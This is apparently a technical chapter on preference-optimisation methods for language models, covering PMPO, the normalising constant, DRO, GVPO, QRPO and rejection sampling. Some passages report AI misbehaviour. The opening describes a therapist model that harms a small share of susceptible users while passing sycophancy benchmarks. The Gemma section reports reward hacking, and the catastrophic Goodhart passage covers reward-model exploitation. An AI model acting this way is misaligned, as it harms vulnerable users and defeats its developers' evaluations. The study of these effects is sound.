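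Tests for sycophancy may miss behaviour aimed at only a few users. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a therapist model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved the scores of harmful models without removing the harm.

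## Learning from rejected responses with preference-based MPO

KTO and BCO learn from a thumbs-down by passing the response's log-ratio through a logistic function. Expectation-maximisation, the method behind MPO and ReST-EM, discards rejected responses. *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) introduces preference-based MPO (PMPO), which also learns from them.

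### Why EM discards failures

The M-step maximises Σ_y q(y) log π(y), with the target q proportional to π_ref(y) p(O=1 | y). MPO's exponential weights are never zero, but with only accept/reject labels, accepted responses get weight 1 and rejected ones get weight 0. If a checker accepts C and D and rejects A and B, about 200 of a thousand samples from the reference policy become training examples. The M-step discards the rest, although A and B still lose probability because C and D gain it.

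In the earlier ten-draw example, with five As, three Bs and two Cs, training only on the accepted responses gives C all the probability, although D is also correct.

### Success as one minus failure

PMPO starts from the fact that a response either succeeds or fails, so p(O=1 | y) = 1 − p(O=0 | y). Let Z′ be the share of the reference policy's responses that fail, which is 0.8 in the example, and let t be the distribution of those failures:

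t(y) = π_ref(y) p(O=0 | y) / Z′.

Here t gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. Substituting 1 − p(O=0 | y) into the M-step splits it into two sums:

Σ q log π = [Σ π_ref log π − Σ π_ref p(O=0 | y) log π] / (1 − Z′).

The first sum is −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, and the second is Z′ Σ t log π. We can therefore write the M-step as

Z′/(1 − Z′) × [−Σ t log π − (1/Z′) KL(π_ref ‖ π)] + constant.

This is still exact EM. The first term in the brackets makes rejected responses less likely, and the second keeps the policy near the reference. MPO added a KL penalty in this direction to stop small samples from distorting the policy, whereas here the penalty comes from the 1 in 1 − p(O=0 | y).

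Abdolmaleki and colleagues then simplify. Both Z′/(1 − Z′) and 1/Z′ differ between prompts. They drop the first factor and replace the second with a constant λ, which leaves the reject-only objective

−Σ t log π − λ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Dropping the first factor changes which prompts get the most weight, though the best policy for any single prompt stays the same. Exact EM gives more weight to hard prompts, as we saw with average log success. At the start of training, the simplified objective instead weights the gradient of each prompt's success rate by 1/Z′. This is 1.1 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and 10 for one it solves 90% of the time, the reverse of the weights under exact EM.

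### How large the KL weight must be

Replacing 1/Z′ has more serious consequences. Apart from a constant, the reject-only objective equals Σ [λπ_ref(y) − t(y)] log π(y). If every bracket is zero or more, and λ is above 1, the best policy is

π(y) = [λπ_ref(y) − t(y)] / (λ − 1).

If any bracket is negative, the objective has no maximum, because training can keep increasing it by pushing the corresponding response's probability closer to zero. With hard labels, where each response always passes or always fails, the brackets are all non-negative only if λ ≥ 1/Z′.

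For the four responses, 1/Z′ is 1.25.

| Response | Reference | Rejected distribution, t | λ = 1.25 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.469 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.063 |

At λ = 1.25, the rejected responses alone recover the exact posterior of 0.75 and 0.25. A larger λ is safe but removes less of the bad behaviour.

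No single λ suits every prompt. A second prompt on which the model fails 20% of the time needs λ ≥ 5, but at that value the success rate on the first prompt rises only from 20% to 25%. According to the paper's appendix, the weight should be lower where failures are common and higher where they are rare, but the paper uses a constant for simplicity.

PMPO can also combine both kinds of label:

α Σ q log π − (1 − α) Σ t log π − λ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

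Here α is the weight on accepted responses, whereas in the density-ratio methods it was the approval rate. The condition for hard labels becomes λ ≥ (1 − α)/Z′. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give a looser rule, λ > 1 − α, and their poster, *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, likewise requires λ ≥ 1 for learning from rejections alone. These thresholds are correct only in the limit where nearly every response fails. On the four responses, λ = 1.1 meets both thresholds, but the objective has no maximum.

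They set λ to 2.0 for rejected responses alone, 0.5 for accepted and rejected responses together (with α = 0.5), and 0 for accepted responses alone. The first value is well above their threshold, and the second is exactly at it.

### What a rejection adds

Rewriting the M-step in terms of failures helps when we work with samples, but it would add no information if we knew p(O=1 | y) for every response. In the ten-draw example, the rejected responses are five As and three Bs, which happen to match t exactly. At λ = 1.25, reject-only training therefore gives C 0.75 and D 0.25, even though D never appeared in the sample. D gets its probability through the KL term, which uses the reference policy's probability for every response.

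That result depends on a favourable sample. With six As, two Bs and two Cs, the estimate of t for A is 0.75, and the objective has no maximum at λ = 1.25. Raising λ to 1.5 restores a maximum but leaves B with a probability of 0.40.

The result also depends on how we calculate the KL term. If we estimate it from the original ten draws instead of using the known probabilities, D again gets no probability and C gets all of it, as if we had trained on the accepted responses. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position, along responses sampled from the reference policy. This comparison covers many continuations that the samples do not contain. Their poster lists the need for an accurate KL estimate as the method's limitation.

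The KL term also avoids a weakness of DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses in a pair without determining which other responses gain the lost probability. Suppose a rater accepts C, rejects B, and doesn't rate A or D. With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, the best policy under PMPO gives C a probability of 0.40 and B 0.05, while A and D keep their reference probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05. This is the objective's only optimum, though a real network may not reach it.

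The paper also compares PMPO with IPO. At α = 0.5, both methods reward the same difference between the log-probabilities of the accepted and rejected responses, up to a constant factor. To limit changes from the reference, PMPO penalises the average of log(π_ref/π), whereas IPO penalises its variance. If training halves the probability of both responses in a recorded pair, IPO's penalty on that pair is zero, because the two log-ratios are still equal. In PMPO's average, each response adds its reference probability times log 2 (about 0.69).

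### Three ways to get the labels

The derivation requires the probabilities of success and failure to add up to 1. When only a reward is available, one version in the paper makes success proportional to exp(r/β) and failure proportional to exp(−r/β). At β = 1 these add up to 7.52 for A and 2 for D, so no single constant scales both sums to 1, and no value of λ makes reject-only training equivalent to conditioning on success. At λ = 2, reject-only training gives the four responses probabilities of 0.23, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.09, while the reward-tilted distribution gives them 0.21, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.16.

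Another version in the appendix divides each exponential by their sum, so the probability of success is exp(r)/[exp(r) + exp(−r)] = σ(2r), a logistic curve. This is a valid likelihood, but the posterior now depends on the zero point of the reward. With the example's rewards, D's posterior probability is 0.23. If we add 2 to every reward, it falls to 0.07, because all four responses now succeed at least half the time and the label distinguishes them less. Human comparisons do not determine that zero point. In the appendix, the likelihood can instead depend on advantages, which measure rewards relative to a baseline.

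For each prompt in the language-model experiment, the program sampled four responses, ranked them with a reward model, and labelled the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected, without using either formula. The table below shows the four responses' chances of success under each approach, with random tie-breaking in the last column.

| Response | exp(r) | σ(2r) | Top two of four | Posterior, top two of four |
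|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The ranking rule ignores how far apart the rewards are. C almost always ranks in the top two because A and B are so common, and it would rank the same with a reward of −0.01 as with −0.5. Since half of all samples succeed, one exact update can at most double a response's probability. The rule also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because a response's label depends on the other samples.

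The rule does, however, settle the choice of λ. Half the responses to every prompt fail by construction, so 1/Z′ is always 2, the λ the paper uses for rejections alone. For both kinds of label at α = 0.5, λ = 1 gives the posterior. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.5, the objective has no maximum if any response succeeds less than a quarter of the time. Response A succeeds 19% of the time, so training would keep pushing its probability towards zero, further than Bayes' rule would.

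Ranking is riskier when rewards depend on chance. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a certain reward of −1 and a tool call that earns 0 with probability 0.6 and −4 otherwise. The tool call is worse on average, at −1.6, but it usually ranks higher. Conditioning on the top two of four samples raises the tool call's share from 50% to 57%. Russo describes a way to avoid this by rescaling the reward to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each sample a success with probability equal to its rescaled reward. The average label then equals the average rescaled reward, and one update lowers the tool call's share from 50% to 44%. This precaution was less necessary in PMPO's control experiments because they ranked actions by a Q-function, which already averages over chance.

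### Tests in simulation

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on standard mathematical functions with many local optima. The policy proposed four points at a time, and the reference was an older copy of the policy, refreshed every 100 steps. The policy found good solutions whether it was trained on accepted points, rejected points or both. Rejected points alone can be enough here because the reference keeps being updated, so each round removes the worse part of an already improved distribution.

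They then used the DeepMind Control Suite, as the MPO experiments had. For each state, the program sampled four actions and labelled the two with the highest Q-values as accepted. PMPO matched or beat MPO. DPO, trained on the best and worst of each four, did well when the policy chose among discrete actions. With bell-curve policies, DPO needed a very high β of 20, learned slowly and ended up with worse policies.

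The experiments tested the theory about λ with five values from 0 to 2. With rejections alone, learning worked only when λ was above 1, and without any KL term the policy could quickly collapse. With accepted actions alone, λ hardly mattered. With both, the best results generally required a value above 0.5. This supports the main prediction, that only rejections need a KL penalty. The five values are too widely spaced to locate the threshold precisely, and values between 1 and 2 can work even though the exact objective may have no maximum there. At λ = 1.5, for example, only actions that fail more than three quarters of the time have their probability pushed towards zero without limit, and losing those actions usually does the policy little harm.

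Learning from rejections helped most clearly in a robotics task, where a simulated arm had to stack coloured shapes using images from three cameras and measurements of its own joints. The training data were 140,000 episodes recorded in an earlier experiment, so the policy could not explore. A value function trained on all of them labelled each action in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted if its advantage was positive and rejected otherwise. Imitating all 140,000 episodes (behaviour cloning) replaced the KL term, since maximising Σ π_ref log π is the same as minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π).

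| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 24 |
| Accepted actions and cloning | 26 |
| Accepted actions alone | 27 |
| Rejected actions and cloning | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and cloning | 93 |

In the table, adding accepted actions to cloning barely increased the reward, while adding rejected actions more than tripled it. The labelled episodes contained few good actions to copy, and cloning alone reproduced the many bad ones. Learning from rejections let the policy avoid those mistakes while still imitating the rest of the data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

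### Gemma and the reward model

For language, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training took about 4,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four responses per prompt. The reward model that ranked the responses had been trained on human comparisons with Bradley–Terry, so the labels still depended on the Bradley–Terry assumption even though PMPO's policy update did not.

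The model learned faster from both kinds of label than from either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. As in the control tasks, learning from rejections alone worked only with a large enough λ. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses better than the original model's.

The comparison also revealed reward hacking. On a separate set of 500 difficult prompts, the version trained on both kinds of label improved fastest, then got worse midway through training as it learned a behaviour that scored well with the reward model but not with GPT-4. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that reward models generally capture superficial features such as length and formatting. Adding rejections doesn't prevent reward hacking, because they come from the same reward model as the acceptances. If the reward model overrates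 long answers, it will also reject good short ones, and PMPO will learn the same bias from both kinds of label.

### Other ways to learn from failures

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, split the old policy into successes and failures, as RDRO does, but estimate the success rate s separately for each prompt. Any policy π proposed for the successes then implies a distribution for the failures, (π_old − sπ)/(1 − s). Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) adjusts π to maximise the probability of the observed failures under that distribution. On the four responses, s is 0.2, and the implied distribution matches the failures exactly when π gives C 0.75 and D 0.25. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers the distribution of successes in general, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

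NFT needs no KL term to keep the objective bounded. Lowering the probability of A from 0.5 to zero improves NFT's log-likelihood by only log(1/0.8), or 0.22, whereas PMPO's rejection term grows without limit. NFT's gradient on a failure's log-probability also shrinks as the failure becomes rare. However, the implied distribution assigns a response negative probability if π raises that response's probability by more than a factor of 1/s, so NFT clips the ratio.

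The method skips prompts on which every sample passes or every sample fails. PMPO can use the prompts on which every sample fails, because it can lower the probability of those failures without having seen a success. But the benefit may be small on a hard problem, because ruling out 16 wrong answers leaves an enormous number of others.

With suitable weights on the prompts, NFT has the same gradient as GRPO when each batch comes from the current policy. GRPO's updates on below-average answers then match those that NFT derives from O = 0. Chen and colleagues report that on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT clearly beat training on correct answers alone and matched or exceeded GRPO in mathematics. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) uses failures more directly. It uses both right and wrong answers to estimate each answer's probability of being correct, and derives a policy from those estimates.

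All these derivations define a target for learning from failures, but real training may not move towards it. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the responses of a fully trained model and checked whether earlier updates had moved the model towards them. In a method for making a model forget data, which trains only on unwanted responses, the updates did this throughout training. In DPO, the updates on rejected responses had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those in training, but late in training they moved the model towards its final responses on a different set of prompts. In PPO and GRPO, the updates on bad responses mainly counteracted those on good responses, which Wang and colleagues interpret as maintaining exploration. They did not test PMPO, but its proof covers only a single update from a fixed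 reference, so their results are a reason to be careful about applying the proof to a whole training run.

### PMPO in Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used a version of PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded gameplay. A neural network learned to predict what the game would show after each action, and the agent practised inside those predictions instead of the real game. The policy update accepts an action if its advantage is zero or more and rejects it otherwise. Because the update uses only the sign of the advantage, tasks with large rewards cannot dominate tasks with small ones.

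They set α to 0.5 and the KL weight to 0.3, below the paper's threshold. They also reversed the penalty to KL(π ‖ π_prior), where the prior is a frozen copy of the policy after imitation training. They chose this direction to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable, since it penalises actions that the prior rarely takes. But reversing the penalty also breaks the derivation. On the four responses, giving A and B zero probability adds only log 5, or 1.61, to the reversed divergence, while the gain from making them less likely has no limit, so with a fixed set of rejections the objective would have no maximum at any λ.

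Dreamer 4 avoids much of this problem by sampling new actions from its current policy. Once the policy stops choosing an action, that action no longer appears among the rejected actions, so nothing pushes its probability down further.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning purely from recorded data. Getting diamonds takes human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. Practising inside its world model's predictions improved on imitation alone, especially for the harder steps. Hafner and colleagues compared the full agent with imitation learners, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than PMPO in particular.

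## Training without computing the normalising constant

With pass-or-fail labels, the normalising constant Z(x) is the reference policy's success rate, which a developer can estimate by counting how many sampled responses pass. Z(x) is much harder to estimate with graded rewards. DPO avoids estimating it by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which makes Z(x) cancel, but a developer with a numerical reward for every response may want to use those rewards directly.

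### Why sampling fails

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. It is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and a modest sample is often enough to estimate an average over a huge population. Matrenok and colleagues point out that Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed under π_ref, not on the text of the responses. A few rare responses can account for almost all of the average, though, and a modest sample may miss them.

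At β = 0.1, Z for the four responses is 0.051, and D contributes 98% of it. The earlier ten-draw sample of five As, three Bs and two Cs has no D, so it gives an estimate of 0.0014, about 37 times too low. If D appears once in ten draws, the estimate is about twice the true value.

Matrenok and colleagues calculate the relative error in estimating the normalising constant Z from n reference-policy samples. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, it is √((exp(1/β²) − 1)/n). A 10% error requires about 170 samples at β = 1 and 5,400 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, a common setting, even a 100% error requires about exp(100) samples, which is roughly 3 × 10^43, though they give it as roughly 10^40. The responses that contribute most to Z have rewards about ten standard deviations above the average, and the reference policy produces a reward that high about once in 10^23 samples.

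### When Z(x) is infinite

For some reward distributions, Z is infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, for which P(reward > r) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so exp(tr) × P(reward > r) grows without limit as r increases, for every t above zero. Z(x) is at least exp(r/β) × P(reward > r) for every r, so for these rewards it is infinite at every temperature and there is no reward-tilted distribution. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, accordingly make a finite Z a condition of the standard formula for the best policy.

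The KL-penalised objective then has no maximum either. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any reward and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves a higher average reward while staying within that divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above r is 1/r², so that rewards above a million occur once in a trillion samples. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 samples gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If those extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, the responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that other policies also score highly, so which policy training produces depends on the training dynamics.

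A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. A search for adversarial text found text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward and 13 to the KL divergence.

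Z can be infinite at low temperatures even when the reward has light tails. For example, if P(reward > r) = exp(−r), Z is β/(β − 1) when the temperature β is above 1 and infinite otherwise. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit.

Changing the penalty can also remove the need for a normalising constant. Moitra and colleagues also consider Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into another. Under that penalty, the best policy shifts each sample to a nearby point with a higher reward. Their samples are points in space generated by diffusion models, so applying the idea to text would first require a sensible distance between responses.

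### Fresh samples and small samples

Policy-gradient methods never need Z(x). The gradient of the penalised objective is the average, over the current policy's own responses, of

[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] ∇log π(y | x).

Subtracting β log Z(x) inside the brackets changes nothing, because ∇log π averages to zero over responses from π. The average is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so a change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total.

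This only works with fresh samples. A developer who reuses responses from an older policy has to weight each one by π/π_old, and *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) stresses how unstable these weights can be. If the new policy makes every token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the weight on the whole response is about 145. PPO and GRPO clip large ratios, which keeps training stable but biases the gradient.

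MPO normalises within a small sample of n responses. Response i gets the weight exp(r_i/β)/Σ_j exp(r_j/β), so the weights add up to 1 whatever Z is. This biases the weights towards the reference policy. With one response, the weight is 1 regardless of the reward, so the model learns nothing from it. With two responses at β = 1, the average weights on A, B, C and D are 0.36, 0.35, 0.21 and 0.08, whereas the exact posterior is 0.21, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.16.

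The bias is worse at low temperatures. At β = 0.1, D should get 98% of the weight, but on average it gets 18% with four samples and 40% with ten. In general, one update using n samples can make a response at most n times as likely. MPO still works under this limit because it makes many small updates and draws each sample from the latest policy, but the limit is a problem for a developer who wants to reach the posterior in a single step.

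### Fitting the formula by regression

Other methods start from the same formula as DPO, in which the reward equals β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x). If we knew V(x), we could train the policy by ordinary regression on one response at a time.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to predict V(x). Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), adjusts both networks to reduce

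½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]².

The method needs only one scored response per prompt, and the score can be as simple as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The loss has a single optimum, at the reward-tilted distribution and the true β log Z(x), as long as the data can contain exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce.

V(x) is essential here, even though it resembles the baseline that reinforcement learning often subtracts to reduce noise. In the four-response example at β = 1, the true V is −1.14. If we set it to zero, the regression's target probabilities become π_ref exp(r), which add up to only 0.319. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and the squared loss is lowest when the other 0.68 goes to a response that rarely appears in the data. Suppose we add a fifth response with a reward of −5, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand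 tries. With V fixed at zero and data from the reference policy, the policy that minimises this loss gives that bad response a probability of 68%.

Richemond and colleagues prove that smaller errors in V cause an error in log π at most proportional to the error in V divided by β, so low temperatures magnify it. The bound also contains the factor 1 − π/μ, where μ is the distribution that the data came from. That factor is zero when the data come from the current policy, which is why policy gradients can ignore V. Richemond and colleagues also report that DRO clearly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older model family, and the evidence does not extend to larger models.

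*FlowRL* (2025) reaches nearly the same loss from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. A network learns log Z(x), and training reduces a "trajectory balance" loss. With the reference policy as the prior, that loss is

[log Z(x) + log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]²,

which is DRO's loss apart from a constant factor. The aim was to make reasoning models spread their probability over all good solutions.

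*GFlowRL* (2026) reports that the learned log Z(x) mostly adds noise for much of training, and that in larger-scale runs this noise overwhelms the rewards. In the example with four responses, the true log Z is −2.98 at β = 0.1. If the untrained network's estimate starts at zero, the loss pushes the probabilities of A, B and C down and leaves D's unchanged, although D should become almost 20 times as likely. *GFlowRL* removes the learned constant, which brings the gradients back to the size they have in GRPO and saves the memory an extra network would need.

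Zhang and colleagues remove V(x) by subtraction. Group variance policy optimisation, or GVPO, takes k scored responses to one prompt and reduces

½ Σ_i [(r_i − r̄) − β(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)]²,

where ℓ_i is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of response i and the bars are averages over the group. V(x) is the same for every response, so it disappears along with the average. In the gradient, each response gets a weight, and the weights add up to zero. If the group is A, B, C and D and training has just begun, the weights at β = 1 are proportional to −1.125, −0.125, 0.375 and 0.875. All four are zero once the policy reaches the reward-tilted distribution.

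With two responses, GVPO's loss equals REBEL's up to a constant factor. It also equals DRO's loss with V set to its best value for that group. Unlike MPO's weights, GVPO's do not bias the optimum when the group is small, because the expected loss over random groups has the same minimum for any group size k of two or more. GVPO can also reuse old responses without the weight of 145, because the loss uses the log-ratio directly and log 145 is only about 5.

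Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique, but it is the posterior relative to whichever policy serves as π_ref. Their standard algorithm uses the previous policy as π_ref, so the reference changes at every step. As with repeated EM updates, the steps compound, so seventy exact steps at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to a single update from the original model at β = 0.0014.

### A reward with a known normaliser

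Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z has a simple formula. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile,

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref.

A response that scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's responses has a quantile of 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like. Averaging exp(q/β) over that range gives

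Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,203, so β log Z is 0.77. QRPO then fits the policy by reducing

[q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]².

At the start of training, a response gains probability only if its quantile is above β log Z. Only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses meet this condition at β = 0.1, the top 5% at β = 0.01 and the top 1% at β = 0.001.

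QRPO still has to estimate the quantile, q. Before training, it samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them and calculates the fraction that the training response matches or beats. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.16 for ten samples. The errors average to zero, so they don't shift the optimum of a squared loss. An estimate of log Z from ten samples would usually be far too low.

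Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the LeetCode programming task, where the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. The model's average pass rate was 20.9% before training. QRPO raised it to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2% and REBEL to 26.1%. Fine-tuning on correct programs alone lowered it to 18.8%.

For chat, they trained 225 models with each method and used separate data to select the best ones. The comparison included SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

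| Starting model and training data | Before | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

QRPO had a clear advantage on Llama but not on Mistral. Without the length correction, it scored about three points below DPO on Mistral with Magpie-Air. QRPO and REBEL also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that this is because their reward model was built to resist that bias, and converting its scores to preferences loses this resistance. If so, the lower bias comes from using the scores directly, which REBEL does without quantiles.

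### A different posterior

QRPO makes Z easy to compute by using a different target, in which the likelihood of optimality is proportional to exp(q/β) instead of exp(r/β). Here are the two posteriors for the four responses at β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference | Quantile | Posterior from rewards | Posterior from quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.220 |
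| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.492 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.270 |

(With only four possible rewards, the quantiles are not evenly spread, and the exact Z is 4,074 instead of 2,203. Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating Z by counting when there are fewer than about ten possible rewards, so the simple formula does not suit pass-or-fail tasks.)

Like PMPO's top-two ranking rule, the quantile discards the distances between rewards. QRPO's target is the same as IPO's when opponents come from the reference policy and the judge always picks the response with the higher reward, because a response's quantile is then its win rate.

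As with MARA, the likelihood depends on the reference policy, which makes the result hard to interpret as Bayesian updating. A better reference policy gives the same response a lower quantile, and therefore a lower chance of "success".

Some developers may prefer the new target. With continuous rewards, no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, so β = 0.1 limits the increase to about tenfold. The resulting policy is close to one that draws 11 responses and keeps the best. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.30 on every prompt. This uniformity resembles MPO's fixed limit and makes β comparable across tasks. The drawback is that QRPO moves the model just as far when all responses to a prompt are nearly equally good as when the best is far better than the rest.

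A developer can transform the quantile with any increasing function f for which Z, now the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, is finite. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, when β is small enough, every smooth increasing f with a finite value and a positive slope at t = 1 leads to the same policy, apart from a rescaling of β. The exact shape of the likelihood therefore hardly matters within this family, though the original rewards may not belong to it.

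We could turn the quantiles back into normally distributed rewards, for which Z is exactly exp(1/(2β²)). But at β = 0.1, the responses that contribute most to Z would have quantiles within about 10^−23 of 1. We could not distinguish these quantiles with any realistic sample, so we could not estimate the rewards accurately.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | How it handles Z(x) | Data for each prompt | Main cost |
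|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Cancels on average | Fresh responses from the current policy | Constant sampling |
| MPO | Normalises over a small sample | Several scored responses | Bias towards the reference policy |
| DRO | Trains a network to predict β log Z | One scored response | Errors in a second network |
| FlowRL | Trains a network to predict log Z | Scored responses | Noise while log Z is inaccurate |
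| GVPO | Subtracts the group average | At least two scored responses | Learns only relative probabilities |
| QRPO | Uses an exact formula | One scored response and some reference samples | A different target |

The follow-up paper *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent comparison. It compares GVPO with eight policy-gradient methods, each used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five samples per prompt. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, GVPO scored 52.0, the best of the other methods 49.3, GRPO 46.7 and the original model 35.0. A repeat with ten random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave GVPO a smaller advantage over GRPO, between 0.6 and 2.0 points on each benchmark. The ten-seed experiment is more reliable evidence than the single large run, and it suggests a real but modest gain.

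Zhang and colleagues also apply the subtraction to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The small model's answers kept getting shorter, so the researchers weighted each response's log-probability by a factor that depends on the response's length. The weighting creates two new normalising constants, one for each model, and both cancel within a group. With a Llama teacher, GVPO averaged 36.0 on the five benchmarks and an ordinary policy gradient averaged 24.8, though the latter lacked the length correction.

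Neither Matrenok and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested DRO, FlowRL or each other's method, so their results don't show which way of handling Z(x) works best.

Knowing Z(x) has one theoretical advantage over cancelling it. Suppose the data contain only responses B and C. Methods that cancel Z, such as DPO and GVPO, can fix the ratio of their probabilities but not the sum. If we know Z at β = 1, regression fixes B at 0.346 and C at 0.285, so both probabilities cannot fall towards zero together, as they can under DPO. The remaining 0.369 can still be split between A and D in any proportion. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses of every possible policy, whereas methods that sample during training need coverage only for the best policy.

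QRPO's experiments partly support this. At β = 0.1, on a dataset of chosen and rejected responses, the chosen ones became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. The formula predicts this drop for the chosen responses, because their average quantile was 0.91, below the threshold of 0.95.

Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where only about the top 0.2% of the reference policy's responses should gain probability. They used as few as one reference response per prompt. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, and at this β a response that loses its single comparison gets a target log-ratio of about −3,300, which no training run will reach. The model has to generalise from what it should avoid to what it should write, and they found that such runs improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.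 For models that must handle many tasks, they recommend several rounds of training at a higher β, with a new reference policy each time.

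## Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution at inference time

A developer can sample from the posterior when a prompt arrives instead of training a network towards it. This works even when the weights are private. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, add that one trained model has to sacrifice accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average, whereas a sampler can use more computation on the current prompt. However, every prompt then takes more computation to answer.

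### Rejection sampling

Drawing responses until a checker accepts one is the simplest case. With graded rewards, the procedure is:

1. Find a number r_max that no response's reward exceeds.
2. Draw a response y from the reference policy.
3. Accept it with probability exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β). Otherwise, go back to step 2.

An accepted response is an exact sample from the reward-tilted distribution. The procedure doesn't use Z(x), which affects only how long it takes. For the four responses, r_max is 0, so the acceptance rate equals Z(x), and a sample takes on average about 3 draws at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1.

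Step 1 is difficult because nobody knows a reward model's highest score. At β = 0.1, setting r_max too high by 1 makes sampling take 22,000 times longer, while setting it too low gives the best responses less probability than they should have.

Long responses lengthen the wait, which is proportional to the largest factor by which tilting raises any response's probability. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), that factor can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens even if tilting at most doubles each token's probability.

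### A Markov chain of rewrites

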